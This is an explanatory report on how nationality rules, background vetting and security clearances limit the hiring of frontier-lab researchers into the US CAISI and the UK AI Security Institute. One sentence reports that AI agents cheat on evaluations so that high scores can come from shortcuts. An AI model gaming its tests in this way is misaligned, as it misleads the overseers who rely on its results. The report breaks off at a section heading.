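# Citizenship and security vetting as barriers to hiring frontier lab researchers into government AI institutes

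## Government AI institutes and the four checks on a recruit

A government AI institute is a state body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The United States and the United Kingdom each have one, and both want to recruit from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. For most jobs, a private company can hire anyone with the right to work in the country, but a government department often can't. Officials also apply nationality rules, check recruits' backgrounds, and restrict some information to people with formal clearance. These rules exclude some researchers entirely and others only from certain posts or projects.

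### The two institutes in late 2026

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It has since been renamed again, and its official NIST page is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The change follows an executive order renaming AI "super intelligence". Dinner (2026), in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, used internal NASA documents to describe the order's effects on that agency. CAISI remains the more convenient name, and most of the center's published work uses it.

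CAISI's staff make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for dangers they can demonstrate, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also assess foreign models, including for backdoors, and help industry write voluntary standards. According to slides that NIST (2026) presented in March, the center's focus areas include tracking the AI contest with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. With these priorities, the center was bound to consider where its employees come from.

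NIST's page on the center gives no headcount. Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a weaker source because it is a post on a commercial site, puts the operating budget at $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to write the center into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. For now the center's existence is fairly precarious. No statute sets out its responsibilities, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026. That month its director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In mid-August the center still had no permanent leader.

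The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is larger and much better funded. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, and the government launched it at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit on AI safety. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. In July 2026 the government announced that it was breaking up the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and moving the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). The institute's website still lists the old department, but its government profile lists the new one. The same reorganization moves security vetting to a new Cabinet Office agency. The institute and the people who vet its recruits will therefore answer to the same part of government, though this does not by itself change any rule.

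In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff and £66 million of funding a year. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), also put the number of technical experts at "over a hundred". Later that month HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. That money will presumably pay for more people, which makes it more pressing to settle whom the institute may hire.

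UK AISI's researchers test leading models before and after release. They examine how much a model could help with a cyberattack, how well its safeguards hold up against misuse, whether it behaves as its makers intended, and whether it could carry out AI research or copy itself without human help. They also build testing software, much of which they give away, and fund outside research. Ministers receive the results as advice. At the end of November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote directly to the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

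Neither institute is a regulator. CAISI works through voluntary agreements. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether UK AISI would get binding powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should handle most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Both institutes therefore have to earn the labs' cooperation by being competent and discreet, which depends on whom they employ.

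### Why they want people from the labs

A test of an AI model measures what the tester can get the model to do. If the tester prompts it clumsily or gives it the wrong tools, a dangerous ability can stay hidden and the report can be falsely reassuring. Tests can also overstate a model's ability. CAISI's staff have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, so a high score may come from a shortcut rather than skill. Someone who has spent years training and debugging these models is more likely to notice either problem and to know which of a developer's answers need a follow-up question.

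UK AISI's recruiters ask for this background. An advert for its Model Transparency team, reposted by Jobs Radar, sought expertise in technical AI safety or "broader experience with frontier LLM research and development" (LLMs are the large language models behind chatbots). It also promised colleagues who had worked at Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. The institute pays its technical staff a "technical talent allowance" on top of the civil service base salary, which suggests that such people are hard to find. Its senior staff have come from the same places. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. But Leung gave up the full-time post at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, according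 to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and the institute now lists Irving as its former chief scientist.

In the speech, Narayan made the case from history. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when the state appointed its first four factory inspectors, who could go and look. The comparison is reasonable, and it supports having experts in government, though not necessarily experts from the companies under inspection. The advert lists a strong record in safety research as an alternative to frontier lab experience, and the institute's staff also come from universities and nonprofits. Frontier lab experience is one kind of expertise the institutes want, and probably the hardest to find elsewhere, since few people outside the labs have trained a model at that scale.

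CAISI also wants outside experts. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions federal hiring, guest researcher arrangements and work with nonprofits as ways to take them on. Of these, only federal hiring makes a person a government employee.

### Four checks that people run together

When someone complains that a researcher "couldn't get cleared" for a government job, the obstacle may have been any of four things:

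1. The right to work in the country. Immigration law settles this, and it binds private employers as well.
2. Eligibility for a government post. Nationality rules determine which citizenships the state accepts, and the answer can differ from one post to the next.
3. Trustworthiness for the post. Officials look into the person's background, such as identity, work history and criminal record, and for more sensitive posts finances and foreign ties. This is vetting.
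4. Access to classified information. A security clearance is a formal decision that a person is eligible to see such information up to a stated level.

A recruit can pass any three of these checks and fail the fourth. Suppose a Canadian engineer who has lived in London for four years, has a valid visa, and still holds a clearance from an earlier government contract applies to UK AISI. If her visa lapses, she fails only on the right to work, because Commonwealth citizenship meets the civil service's nationality rules but doesn't entitle her to work in Britain. If she has her visa but applies for a post reserved for UK nationals, she fails only on nationality. If the post is open to her but the new background check finds a dismissal she left off her CV, she fails vetting, even though her old clearance stands until it is withdrawn. If her record is clean, she may get the job and still find that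 one project needs a higher clearance, for which applicants are usually expected to have lived in the UK for ten years.

A recruit needs the right to work, an eligible nationality and a satisfactory background check to get the post. Unless the post itself requires a security clearance, she can often take the job without one and stay off part of the work.

Real hiring rules draw the same distinctions. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical roles and will sponsor their visas. Applicants for non-technical roles must meet the civil service nationality requirements, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. An American machine learning engineer with no ties to Britain could therefore join as a researcher but would probably be ineligible for a strategy job. Vetting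 is a separate requirement that varies by role, and some roles need none. Nationality is a much bigger obstacle in the United States, since most federal civilian posts go to citizens.

Some of the confusion comes from vocabulary. People in Britain use "vetting" and "clearance" interchangeably because one investigation often serves both to approve a person for a post and to give them access to classified files. UK AISI's careers page, for example, spells out the vetting level SC as "Security Clearance", though its official name is Security Check, then refers to "vettings" at that level and "clearances" at the level above. An applicant who reads that a job "needs SC" can't tell from this whether the work involves classified material.

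Passing all four checks doesn't guarantee a job. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had just left Anthropic, to run CAISI, and then replaced Burns with Fall. A department official told The Daily Signal that the department had decided to move in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Representative Ro Khanna (2026) wrote in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that Burns was out after four days and that many people attributed this to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. If they are right, the obstacle was political, and reforming citizenship or vetting rules would not have removed it.

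### Three grades of sensitivity

Whether an institute needs all four checks depends on what the recruit will handle, and much of the work is not secret. CAISI has published evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. NIST also lists a report on how practitioners monitor AI systems and a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined. On November 24, 2026, the center released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. The draft is about measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. UK AISI also publishes its research and testing software. A researcher whose work will all be published must be hired lawfully and pass a basic background check, but it is hard to see what a clearance would protect.

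Confidential access to unreleased models is more sensitive. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that UK AISI was one of only a few organizations to have had access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release. Staff with this access may learn what a company is about to launch, how it built the model and where the safeguards fail. All of this information is commercially valuable to competitors, and criminals could use the safeguard weaknesses.

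Commercial confidentiality differs from classification. A company decides who may see its secrets, normally by contract, and the usual remedy for a leak is a lawsuit or an end to cooperation. Information is classified when a government decides that disclosing it would damage national security. Only cleared people who need it for their work may then see it, and leaking it can be a crime. A foreign researcher with no clearance can work on an unreleased model inside a lab, and the company's secrets alone would not require that researcher to have a clearance to test the same model for a government.

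There is still a good reason to vet people at this grade, because the labs share their models voluntarily and can stop. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from UK AISI, and the report came up in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Whatever the reason in that case, a leak by a badly chosen recruit would give every developer an excuse to withhold its models.

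Classified testing is the most sensitive grade, and it always requires a clearance. It covers work on weapons or cyberattacks that draws on state secrets, such as real weapon designs, software flaws known only to a government, or intelligence on an adversary's capabilities. The subject alone does not make a test classified, and CAISI's remit is to lead "unclassified evaluations" that include biosecurity and chemical weapons. UK AISI has close links to organisations that do classified work. ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* reported that ministers, when they renamed the institute, said it would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. Security Informed (2025) reported a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The institute's interim director in June 2026 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

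The boundary between the grades moved in the United States in 2026. On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of advanced models. A week later The Wall Street Journal reported on White House moves to rein in CAISI. In *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited reports that the center had been ordered to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. He asked the White House to let it continue its work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. If there was such an order, it was not a complete ban, because the assessment of Z.ai's model and the November draft both came after it. In August, Khanna made the narrower complaint that CAISI had stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship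 in Chinese models.

For a researcher without a clearance, the executive order matters more than the dispute over publication. Anyone CAISI can lawfully employ can still work on its unclassified evaluations. The cyber benchmarks now belong to agencies that require clearances for the people who run them, and under the order the NSA's director decides when AI developers and outside researchers may see the results.

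## US citizenship rules for federal posts

Two citizenship rules largely determine whom CAISI can lawfully employ. The first restricts appointments to the competitive service, the federal civilian posts that agencies fill under the standard hiring rules. The second, a clause in each year's spending laws, limits which noncitizens agencies may pay as federal employees. A president made the appointment rule, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, can grant exceptions to it. OPM cannot waive the pay rule, which Congress sets. A foreign researcher who gets an exception to the first rule can therefore still be barred from CAISI's payroll by the second.

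According to OPM's *Do I have to be a US citizen to apply*, applicants for federal jobs must generally be US citizens or nationals. Nationals who aren't citizens come from American Samoa and nearby Swains Island. Even vacancies marked "Open to the public" are open only to these two groups, which excludes green card holders.

### How the appointment rule survived the Supreme Court

The Civil Service Commission, OPM's predecessor, required citizenship from its creation in 1883, although neither Congress nor the president had told it to. By 1970 its regulation limited most competitive posts to citizens and natives of American Samoa. That December, five Chinese permanent residents living in San Francisco sued. All were qualified for the jobs they wanted. The Post Office had dismissed Kae Cheong Lui after ten days of satisfactory work because his file showed he was not a citizen. Mow Sun Wong,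 who had been an electrical engineer in China, could not work as a janitor for the General Services Administration. Francene Lum, who had a master's degree and 15 years of teaching experience, could not take the exam for a job evaluating educational programs.

In *Hampton v. Mow Sun Wong* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the residents by five votes to four, but on narrow grounds. The majority assumed, without deciding, that Congress or the president could exclude every noncitizen from the civil service. It objected that the Civil Service Commission, a personnel agency, had done so alone. Excluding millions of lawful residents from a major part of the economy deprived them of liberty, so due process required either that Congress or the president, who had admitted them, make the decision, or that the Commission justify it by reasons within its own responsibilities.

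The government's lawyers had argued that a closed civil service gave the president something to trade in treaty negotiations, encouraged immigrants to naturalize, and saved officials the trouble of sorting sensitive posts from ordinary ones. The majority replied that the Commission's job was to run an efficient civil service, and that treaties and naturalization were outside it. Administrative convenience was a proper concern for the Commission, but nothing showed that it had ever weighed a simple ban against the value of a larger pool of applicants. The sorting also did not look especially hard, since in 1974 the Postal Service had opened its jobs to permanent residents, apart from senior executive posts and those it considered sensitive. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting, thought that nobody has a protected liberty interest in getting a federal job, and that courts should not police how the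 political branches divide up policy on foreigners.

The judgment left the president free to impose a ban, and three months later Ford (1976) issued nearly the same one in *Executive Order 11935*. Only citizens and nationals could take the competitive examination or receive a competitive appointment. The Commission could make exceptions for temporary appointments, or in specific cases where the efficiency of the service required it. In an accompanying *Letter to the Speaker of the House and the President of the Senate* (1976), Ford wrote that keeping the long-standing policy was in the national interest and that hiring noncitizens "precipitously" would harm efficiency, but he offered little further argument. He also urged Congress to address the question promptly. The order is still the basis of the rule.

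The same plaintiffs challenged the order and lost. In *Mow Sun Wong v. K Campbell*, Barnes (1980) wrote for the federal appeals court in California that encouraging noncitizens to naturalize was a sufficient reason for the ban, as another appeals court had accepted in 1978. Barnes also observed that Ford's main aim seemed to be keeping things as they were.

The courts did not uphold the general ban as a protection against spies or leaks. In 1976 the Supreme Court agreed that the need for undivided loyalty can justify requiring citizenship for sensitive posts, but that reasoning does not extend to the janitors and typists the ban also covers. There may be a good security case for keeping foreign researchers out of CAISI, but it would have to rest on what CAISI's staff handle rather than on the history of the rule.

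### The exception for noncitizens

The text of Ford's order is now section 7.3 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. CustomsMobile's *§ 7.3* (2026), a reprint on a private site, has it almost word for word, with OPM in place of the Commission. A companion regulation, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *§ 338.101* (2025), limits competitive appointments, as well as transfers and reinstatements, to people who are citizens or owe "permanent allegiance" to the United States. The Supreme Court held that section invalid in 1976, and its wording has barely changed, but Ford ordered the same restriction after the ruling.

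Section 338.101 lets agencies appoint a noncitizen without a competitive examination "in rare cases", and they seldom do so. The more usual route is Schedule A, a list of jobs that OPM has exempted from the competitive service because ordinary examining doesn't suit them. One entry, paragraph (bb) of section 213.3102, covers posts "when filled by aliens in the absence of qualified citizens". According to eCFR's *Part 213—Excepted Service* (2026), the agency needs OPM's prior approval unless OPM has delegated that power to it.

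When a noncitizen fills a competitive service post, OPM moves the post into the excepted service for as long as she holds it, rather than admitting her to the competitive service. The excepted service consists of federal civilian posts that law or regulation exempts from the standard hiring rules.

Paragraph (bb) sets no time limit on appointments, and Schedule A's general provisions let an agency make them permanent or nonpermanent. Temporary appointments are normally limited to one year plus a one-year extension, but this limit does not apply to fixed terms longer than a year, which do not count as temporary. CAISI could therefore, in principle, keep a foreign researcher for a whole career.

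The Commerce Department, NIST's parent, restricts the careers of the noncitizens it hires. Its bulletin on hiring them dates from July 2007, according to a department index, and its *Non-Citizens Hiring* page still lists the bulletin as active. In the copy posted by the Commerce Department (2023), a noncitizen hired under paragraph (bb) gains no standing in the competitive service. Her managers cannot promote or reassign her to another competitive post unless no qualified citizen is available for that one either. She also cannot hold a post with significant authority over the management of the department or any of its units, and the department defines management broadly, to include planning, policy formulation and the supervision of operations. Under these terms, a noncitizen could run CAISI's tests but could not direct the center, and she probably could not lead a team or decide which risks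 the center should test for next.

### What CAISI would have to show

To hire her at all, CAISI would have to send a request through three offices. The department's human resources director considers it first. The department's security office then assesses the risk of employing her, and OPM makes the final decision. The request must describe:

- her qualifications and proposed duties
- the security level of the post
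- the vacancy announcement and what the agency did to recruit for it
- the other candidates' applications, with a detailed justification for not selecting them

Other departments have set similar requirements. A 2005 Department of Agriculture checklist required proof that managers could find no citizen who had the basic qualifications and wanted the job, and that few if any Americans had the necessary skills.

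The exception is hard to use because it applies only when no qualified citizen is available. Suppose CAISI advertises for an engineer to build tests of AI agents, and the strongest applicant is a French researcher who spent four years training models at a frontier lab. Another applicant is an American with a good doctorate and no lab experience. If the American meets the advertised requirements, the exception does not apply, however much stronger the French researcher is.

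CAISI could require frontier lab experience. That would shrink the applicant pool, but plenty of Americans work at the labs, and one of them might apply. Reviewers would also see the announcement and could ask whether CAISI had written it to fit one person. The exception works best for a skill that almost nobody has, and doesn't help much when an agency wants to hire the best applicant, as the labs do.

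The executive order covers only the competitive service, so an agency filling a post that was excepted from the start does not have to prove that no qualified citizen is available. Some Schedule A entries might suit a lab researcher. One covers fellowships and exchange programs with industry, including those meant to "bring experienced practitioners to the agency", with appointments of up to four years. Another covers scientific and technical experts employed as temporary or intermittent consultants.

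An agency can also have its own authority to appoint noncitizens. NASA may appoint up to 150 noncitizen scientists with special qualifications in aeronautical and space research. An appointment under paragraph (bb) would need approval from both NASA's administrator and OPM, which explains why NASA uses its own authority more than any other to appoint foreign nationals. A similar authority for AI evaluation would let CAISI appoint a noncitizen without first searching for a qualified citizen, but it would not by itself settle whether CAISI could pay that person.

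### The pay restriction

The pay clause is older than Ford's order and has a different purpose. In 1938, Representative Starnes proposed barring the use of money in a pending spending bill to pay federal employees who were not citizens. The aim was to favor Americans during the mass unemployment of the Depression. The House agreed without opposition. The Senate softened the clause, allowing agencies to pay people who owed allegiance to the United States, existing employees, and noncitizens whose skills the government could not find among citizens. Congress has included some version in its spending laws every year since 1939, adding and removing exemptions as wars and alliances changed. In 1943, for example, it exempted nationals of America's wartime allies.

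The version of the clause now in force comes from the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026, which became law in February (Compliance Alliance, *Became Law*, 2026). The text published by the U.S. Congress has a title of government-wide provisions, where this clause normally appears. The act covered the fiscal year ending on September 30. On September 2, President Trump signed a stopgap law (Williams, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*, 2026) that extends current spending only through December 11, 2026 (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump signs bill to avert government shutdown before midterm elections*). The next spending law could change the clause.

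The clause applies to employees whose post of duty is in the continental United States, which here means every state except Hawaii. It covers money from "this or any other Act", so an agency cannot get around it by drawing on a different budget. In the form Congress has used in recent years, agencies may pay four groups:

- US citizens
- lawful permanent residents (green card holders) who are seeking citizenship
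- refugees and people granted asylum who have declared that they intend to become permanent residents and then citizens
- people who owe allegiance to the United States

Congress usually copies the clause from year to year, so the 2026 version is probably the same, but an agency must apply the text in force when it hires.

A green card alone is not enough, because the holder must also be "seeking citizenship." The clause takes the meaning of that phrase from a section of immigration law under which a permanent resident must apply to naturalize within six months of first becoming eligible. Most people become eligible after five years with a green card, and spouses of citizens after three. A researcher who got her green card two years ago has missed no deadline and should qualify if she means to become a citizen. If she has held it for nine years and never applied, she probably does not qualify,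 and on a strict reading, applying late would not help her until she became a citizen.

Employees prove their status by signed affidavit. Under the wording proposed for fiscal year 2024, published on the government site govinfo, permanent residents and refugees had to submit the affidavit before starting work and update it as necessary. A false affidavit was a felony, punishable by a fine of up to $4,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The government could also sue to recover salary paid in breach of the clause. A researcher who is unsure of her status therefore takes some personal risk by accepting the job.

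The fourth group is the least clear. The Civil Service Commission's regulation used the phrase "permanent allegiance", which the Commission took to cover only natives of American Samoa. The Supreme Court pointed out in *Hampton* that the spending laws referred simply to "allegiance" and that a noncitizen can take an oath of allegiance. It therefore called the category "plainly more flexible" than the Commission's. Read literally, that could let agencies pay any noncitizen willing to swear an oath, which would make the conditions on permanent residents and refugees pointless. No sensible personnel office would rely on that reading, because the government can demand the salary back if it is wrong.

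The exemptions from the citizenship rule offer CAISI very little. The fiscal 2025 budget text on govinfo exempted people already employed by the government when the act became law, international broadcasters, temporary translators, emergency field staff for up to 60 days, and some foreign wildland firefighters. It did not exempt nationals of allied countries. Older versions did, and they also named citizens of Ireland, Israel and the Philippines, so advice based on them would wrongly suggest that a British or Israeli researcher could join the payroll because of nationality alone. The 2025 text also lacks the 1938 exemption for skills that no citizen could supply, which would help CAISI most.

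The rules exclude people on temporary visas most completely. A researcher on an H-1B, the common visa for skilled workers, can earn a very large salary at a frontier lab but cannot draw a federal salary. Having permission to work in the US does not change this. The Congressional Research Service's *Are DACA Recipients Eligible for Federal Employment?* concluded that the yearly spending laws barred most noncitizens from federal employment, including immigrants who arrived as children and hold renewable work permits.

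### Applying the rules to a CAISI post

An official could work through five steps to determine whether CAISI can hire a particular researcher as an employee. The pay clause comes early because no one in the executive branch can waive it.

1. Check that immigration law allows her to work in the United States. If it doesn't, CAISI cannot employ her.
2. Check whether she is a citizen or national. If she is, both citizenship rules are satisfied and the remaining steps don't apply.
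3. Check whether the pay clause covers her, as a permanent resident seeking citizenship, as a refugee or asylee who has made the declaration, or through an exemption. If not, stop, unless another law specifically allows the payment.
4. Check which service the post belongs to. In the excepted service, the appointment rule does not apply. In the competitive service, CAISI must show that no qualified citizen is available and get OPM's approval.
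5. Check the Commerce Department's own conditions. The post must not involve significant management authority, and the security office must accept the risk.

A Canadian at Anthropic on a temporary work visa fails at step 3, even if no one else in the world can do the job and OPM would approve her. An Indian engineer at OpenAI who got a green card two years ago and plans to naturalize passes step 3. He would still lose a competitive post to any qualified American who applied, but that restriction would not apply to a four-year exchange fellowship. An Iranian-born researcher who naturalized last year passes at step 2. Her birthplace and whether she has kept her first nationality don't matter under these two rules, though investigators may well ask about both when they vet her.

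The pay clause covers only posts in the continental United States, so it does not apply in Hawaii, though the appointment rule still does. A post in a foreign country can be exempt from both, because agencies may recruit noncitizens abroad for overseas posts without following the civil service laws. CAISI could in theory employ a British researcher in London whom it could not employ in Maryland. Both rules cover only federal employees, so they do not apply to guest researchers or contractors' staff.

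### Proposals to tighten the pay clause

Green card holders who now pass step 3 are the most likely to lose from a change in the law. The White House's *General Provisions Government-Wide* (2026), part of its April budget proposal for fiscal year 2027, limits the people agencies may pay to citizens and those who owe allegiance to the United States. Permanent residents and refugees would no longer qualify. Noncitizens already on the federal payroll when the act became law could stay, so CAISI could keep paying the permanent residents it already employed but could not pay any who applied later.

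Congress has not adopted this proposal, and presidents' budgets often fail. The idea has some support in the House, where Representative Nancy Mace introduced a bill in May 2026 to restrict federal employment of noncitizens by permanent law. The bill went to the House oversight committee, according to WTFVote's *To amend title 5, United States Code* (2026). A permanent restriction would be harder to undo than a clause that Congress has to renew every year.

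Congress could just as easily loosen the rule for CAISI. The White House's draft begins "Unless otherwise specified in law", so another statute can override the clause for a particular agency or kind of job. Representative Obernolte's bill to write the center into law would be a natural place for such an exemption. The exemption could cover perhaps a few dozen technical posts and still require a background check for each person. If it also placed those posts in the excepted service, CAISI would not have to prove each time that no American could do the work.

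## US background investigations and security clearances

An American citizen meets both the appointment rule and the pay rule, but the government still has to investigate her before she can work at CAISI. Nearly everyone who gets this far is presumably a citizen, because NIST says on the center's careers page that employment there requires US citizenship, which leaves little room for the exceptions the law allows. But some American researchers were born abroad, kept a second nationality or have parents in another country, and investigators consider these foreign ties.

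### Rating the post

Officials first rate the job itself, on two scales. Risk is the damage a bad employee could do to the public's trust in the government. Sensitivity is the damage he could do to national security. Together the ratings determine how deeply investigators look into whoever gets the job. The main kinds of post are:

- Low-risk, non-sensitive posts, which need only a basic background check. NIST (2026) advertised one in May and marked the security clearance as "Not Required".
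- Public trust posts, where an employee could do moderate or serious harm to the public but not to national security. Someone who handles personal records might hold one. The investigation goes deeper, but passing it gives no access to classified information.
- Posts needing a Secret clearance, for information whose release could seriously damage national security.
- Posts needing a Top Secret clearance, for information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage.
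- Posts needing access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI), which mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. SCI is a set of compartments, each with its own list of approved people, and not a level above Top Secret. Job notices usually ask for the two together, as "TS/SCI".

A post can also be classed as sensitive without involving classified information. Officials could plausibly class a CAISI job testing unreleased models with their safeguards removed as sensitive, since someone who stole such a model could do a lot of harm with it. They would then judge the recruit by the same guidelines they use for clearances.

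### The questionnaire and the investigation

A researcher can't apply for a clearance on her own. An agency or contractor has to sponsor her for a post that needs one. She then fills in a questionnaire, normally Standard Form 86 for national security posts. It covers about ten years of homes and jobs, and seven years of foreign travel, foreign contacts, drug use and money troubles. She must also list her relatives and their citizenships. The question on foreign contacts includes people with whom she has close ties of affection, influence, common interest or obligation. A researcher on a very international team could find it hard to tell which colleagues she has to list.

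The government has used the same three questionnaires for more than 30 years, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who oversee vetting reform. Agencies are introducing a single form with simpler questions, but by the end of June 2026 they had collected only a few hundred copies, all in an early trial with people updating old forms. A new recruit will probably still fill out one of the old questionnaires. Mistakes cause delays, because each case that investigators send back takes 12.5 days on average to fix.

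The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, carries out most federal background investigations. Its investigators check police, court and credit records, and confirm degrees and past jobs. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know her. Years spent abroad slow the investigation because American investigators can't easily get records in places such as Shanghai or Tehran. DCSA is also responsible for 85% of federal clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

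### Why clearances go to citizens

Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, sets the basic terms of access to classified information and generally reserves clearances for US citizens (Federal Register, 1995). The order includes no separate justification for this restriction, and its preamble simply refers to the people in question as "those Americans upon whom we rely" (The American Presidency Project).

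The reasons are fairly easy to infer from its other terms. An applicant's history must show loyalty to the United States and freedom from conflicting allegiances, and a foreign citizen by definition owes some allegiance to another state. Investigators must also be able to reconstruct the applicant's past. Finally, a government that gives a secret to a foreign citizen must consider that the citizen's country may obtain it.

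This last concern shapes the order's main exception. An agency can give a noncitizen what officials call a Limited Access Authorization, which is not a clearance, if several conditions hold:

- The agency has a compelling reason connected with its mission, and the person has special expertise.
- The access covers only a specific program, project or contract.
- The material is no more highly classified than the United States would release to her country.
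- Investigators can adequately check the last ten years of her life.

The head of an agency can waive these conditions for the sake of substantial national security interests.

Suppose a government project needs a French engineer for a classified test because she is unusually skilled at getting models to attack industrial control systems. The agency could let her see the underlying material for that test if the United States would share it with France, but she would need new approval for the next test. A Chinese engineer with the same skill could see almost no classified material, because the United States would release almost none to China.

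An authorization does not make a noncitizen, even one from a close ally, a substitute for a cleared American. Under the Pentagon's rules for contractors, it goes no higher than Secret and excludes intelligence information, so its holder could not fill a post that needs TS/SCI. It also does not remove the pay restriction, so the French engineer would have to work for a contractor or find some other lawful arrangement. The order's definition of an employee includes contractors' staff.

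### How the guidelines treat a lab researcher

For citizens, officials called adjudicators make the decision using 13 guidelines in *SEAD 4*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The director approved it in December 2016, and it took effect in June 2017. It covers both clearances and sensitive posts. Each guideline sets out a concern, the facts that might disqualify someone, and the facts that might mitigate that concern. Adjudicators also weigh the person's life as a whole, and resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. The Department of Energy, which controls access to nuclear weapons information, has adopted the same standards.

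Five subjects are likely to come up with someone from a frontier lab.

A researcher's relatives abroad are probably the most serious obstacle to her clearance. Adjudicators worry that a foreign government could put pressure on her through her family, or that she might feel torn. They look at which country the relatives live in, what they do there, and how close she is to them. Parents who run a bakery in Toronto are not much of a problem, but parents who work at a state university in China are a problem even if nobody has ever approached them. The guidelines allow two main answers. She can show that her relatives' circumstances make it unlikely that she would ever have to choose between them and the United States, or that her ties to the United States are so deep and long-standing that she would choose it. A spouse, children, a house and 15 years in California all help with the second answer.

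An Iranian-born researcher who naturalized last year has had less time than a longtime citizen to build a case for a clearance. If her parents still live in Tehran, she may well, through no fault of her own, be denied one.

Foreign colleagues, co-authors and friends raise the same concern, usually to a smaller degree. Tully Legal's *The Hazards of Being a Global Citizen and Doing Classified Work*, a law firm's guide, explains that adjudicators ask whether a contact could create a conflict of interest or expose the applicant to coercion. Casual and infrequent contact is a mitigating condition. A researcher who emails a co-author in Singapore twice a year shouldn't be denied a clearance for it, but she might be if a former supervisor who now advises the Chinese military still sends her job offers. Having promptly reported the contact when required helps her case. Leaving it off the form can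 hurt her more than the contact itself, because the omission raises a separate concern under the guideline on personal conduct.

A second citizenship alone no longer disqualifies an American from a security clearance. Under the 2005 guidelines, exercising the rights of another citizenship, for instance by holding a foreign passport, could be disqualifying. ClearanceJobs (2017), a news and recruitment site for people with clearances, described the rewriting of this rule as the only major change in the 2017 guidelines. Adjudicators now look for a conflict with American interests or an attempt to conceal the other citizenship, and they expect dual citizens to use their US passports when entering or leaving the United States. Mitigating conditions include having acquired the other nationality at birth and being willing to renounce it if it conflicts with American interests.

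Drug use can be a problem for applicants who live in San Francisco, where cannabis shops operate openly, because the guidelines follow federal law rather than California's. Current illegal use bars a clearance. Past use doesn't necessarily, particularly if it was long ago or infrequent. Applicants can strengthen their case with a record of abstinence and a signed promise not to use drugs again, but lying about past use would hurt it. The directive doesn't set a fixed waiting period, though someone who tried psychedelics twice in graduate school has a much better case than someone who stopped using drugs last month to apply for a job.

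The guidelines on personal finances mostly address debt, because an employee in serious debt might sell secrets. Adjudicators accept that illness or a layoff can cause debt, and they give credit for an honest effort to repay it. Few lab researchers will have this problem, but they may need to explain sudden wealth. Payslips and records of share sales should be enough. Property and investments abroad fall under the guideline on foreign influence, and they matter less when they are a small share of the applicant's wealth. For example, a $200,000 apartment in Taipei gives little leverage over someone with $5 million in American stock.

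A researcher's shares in an American frontier lab raise little concern about foreign influence, but they can create a conflict of interest that a security clearance doesn't resolve. A federal employee generally can't work on a matter that affects her own financial interests. The researcher may have to sell the shares, which can be hard if the lab is private, or avoid working on that lab's models, which would defeat much of the purpose of hiring her.

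If adjudicators refuse a researcher a clearance, Executive Order 12968 entitles her to a written explanation, as detailed as national security permits, and a chance to reply and appeal. Contractors' employees can get a hearing before an administrative judge under the Department of Defense's *Defense Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Review Program* (1992), but all of these steps are slow.

### After the clearance

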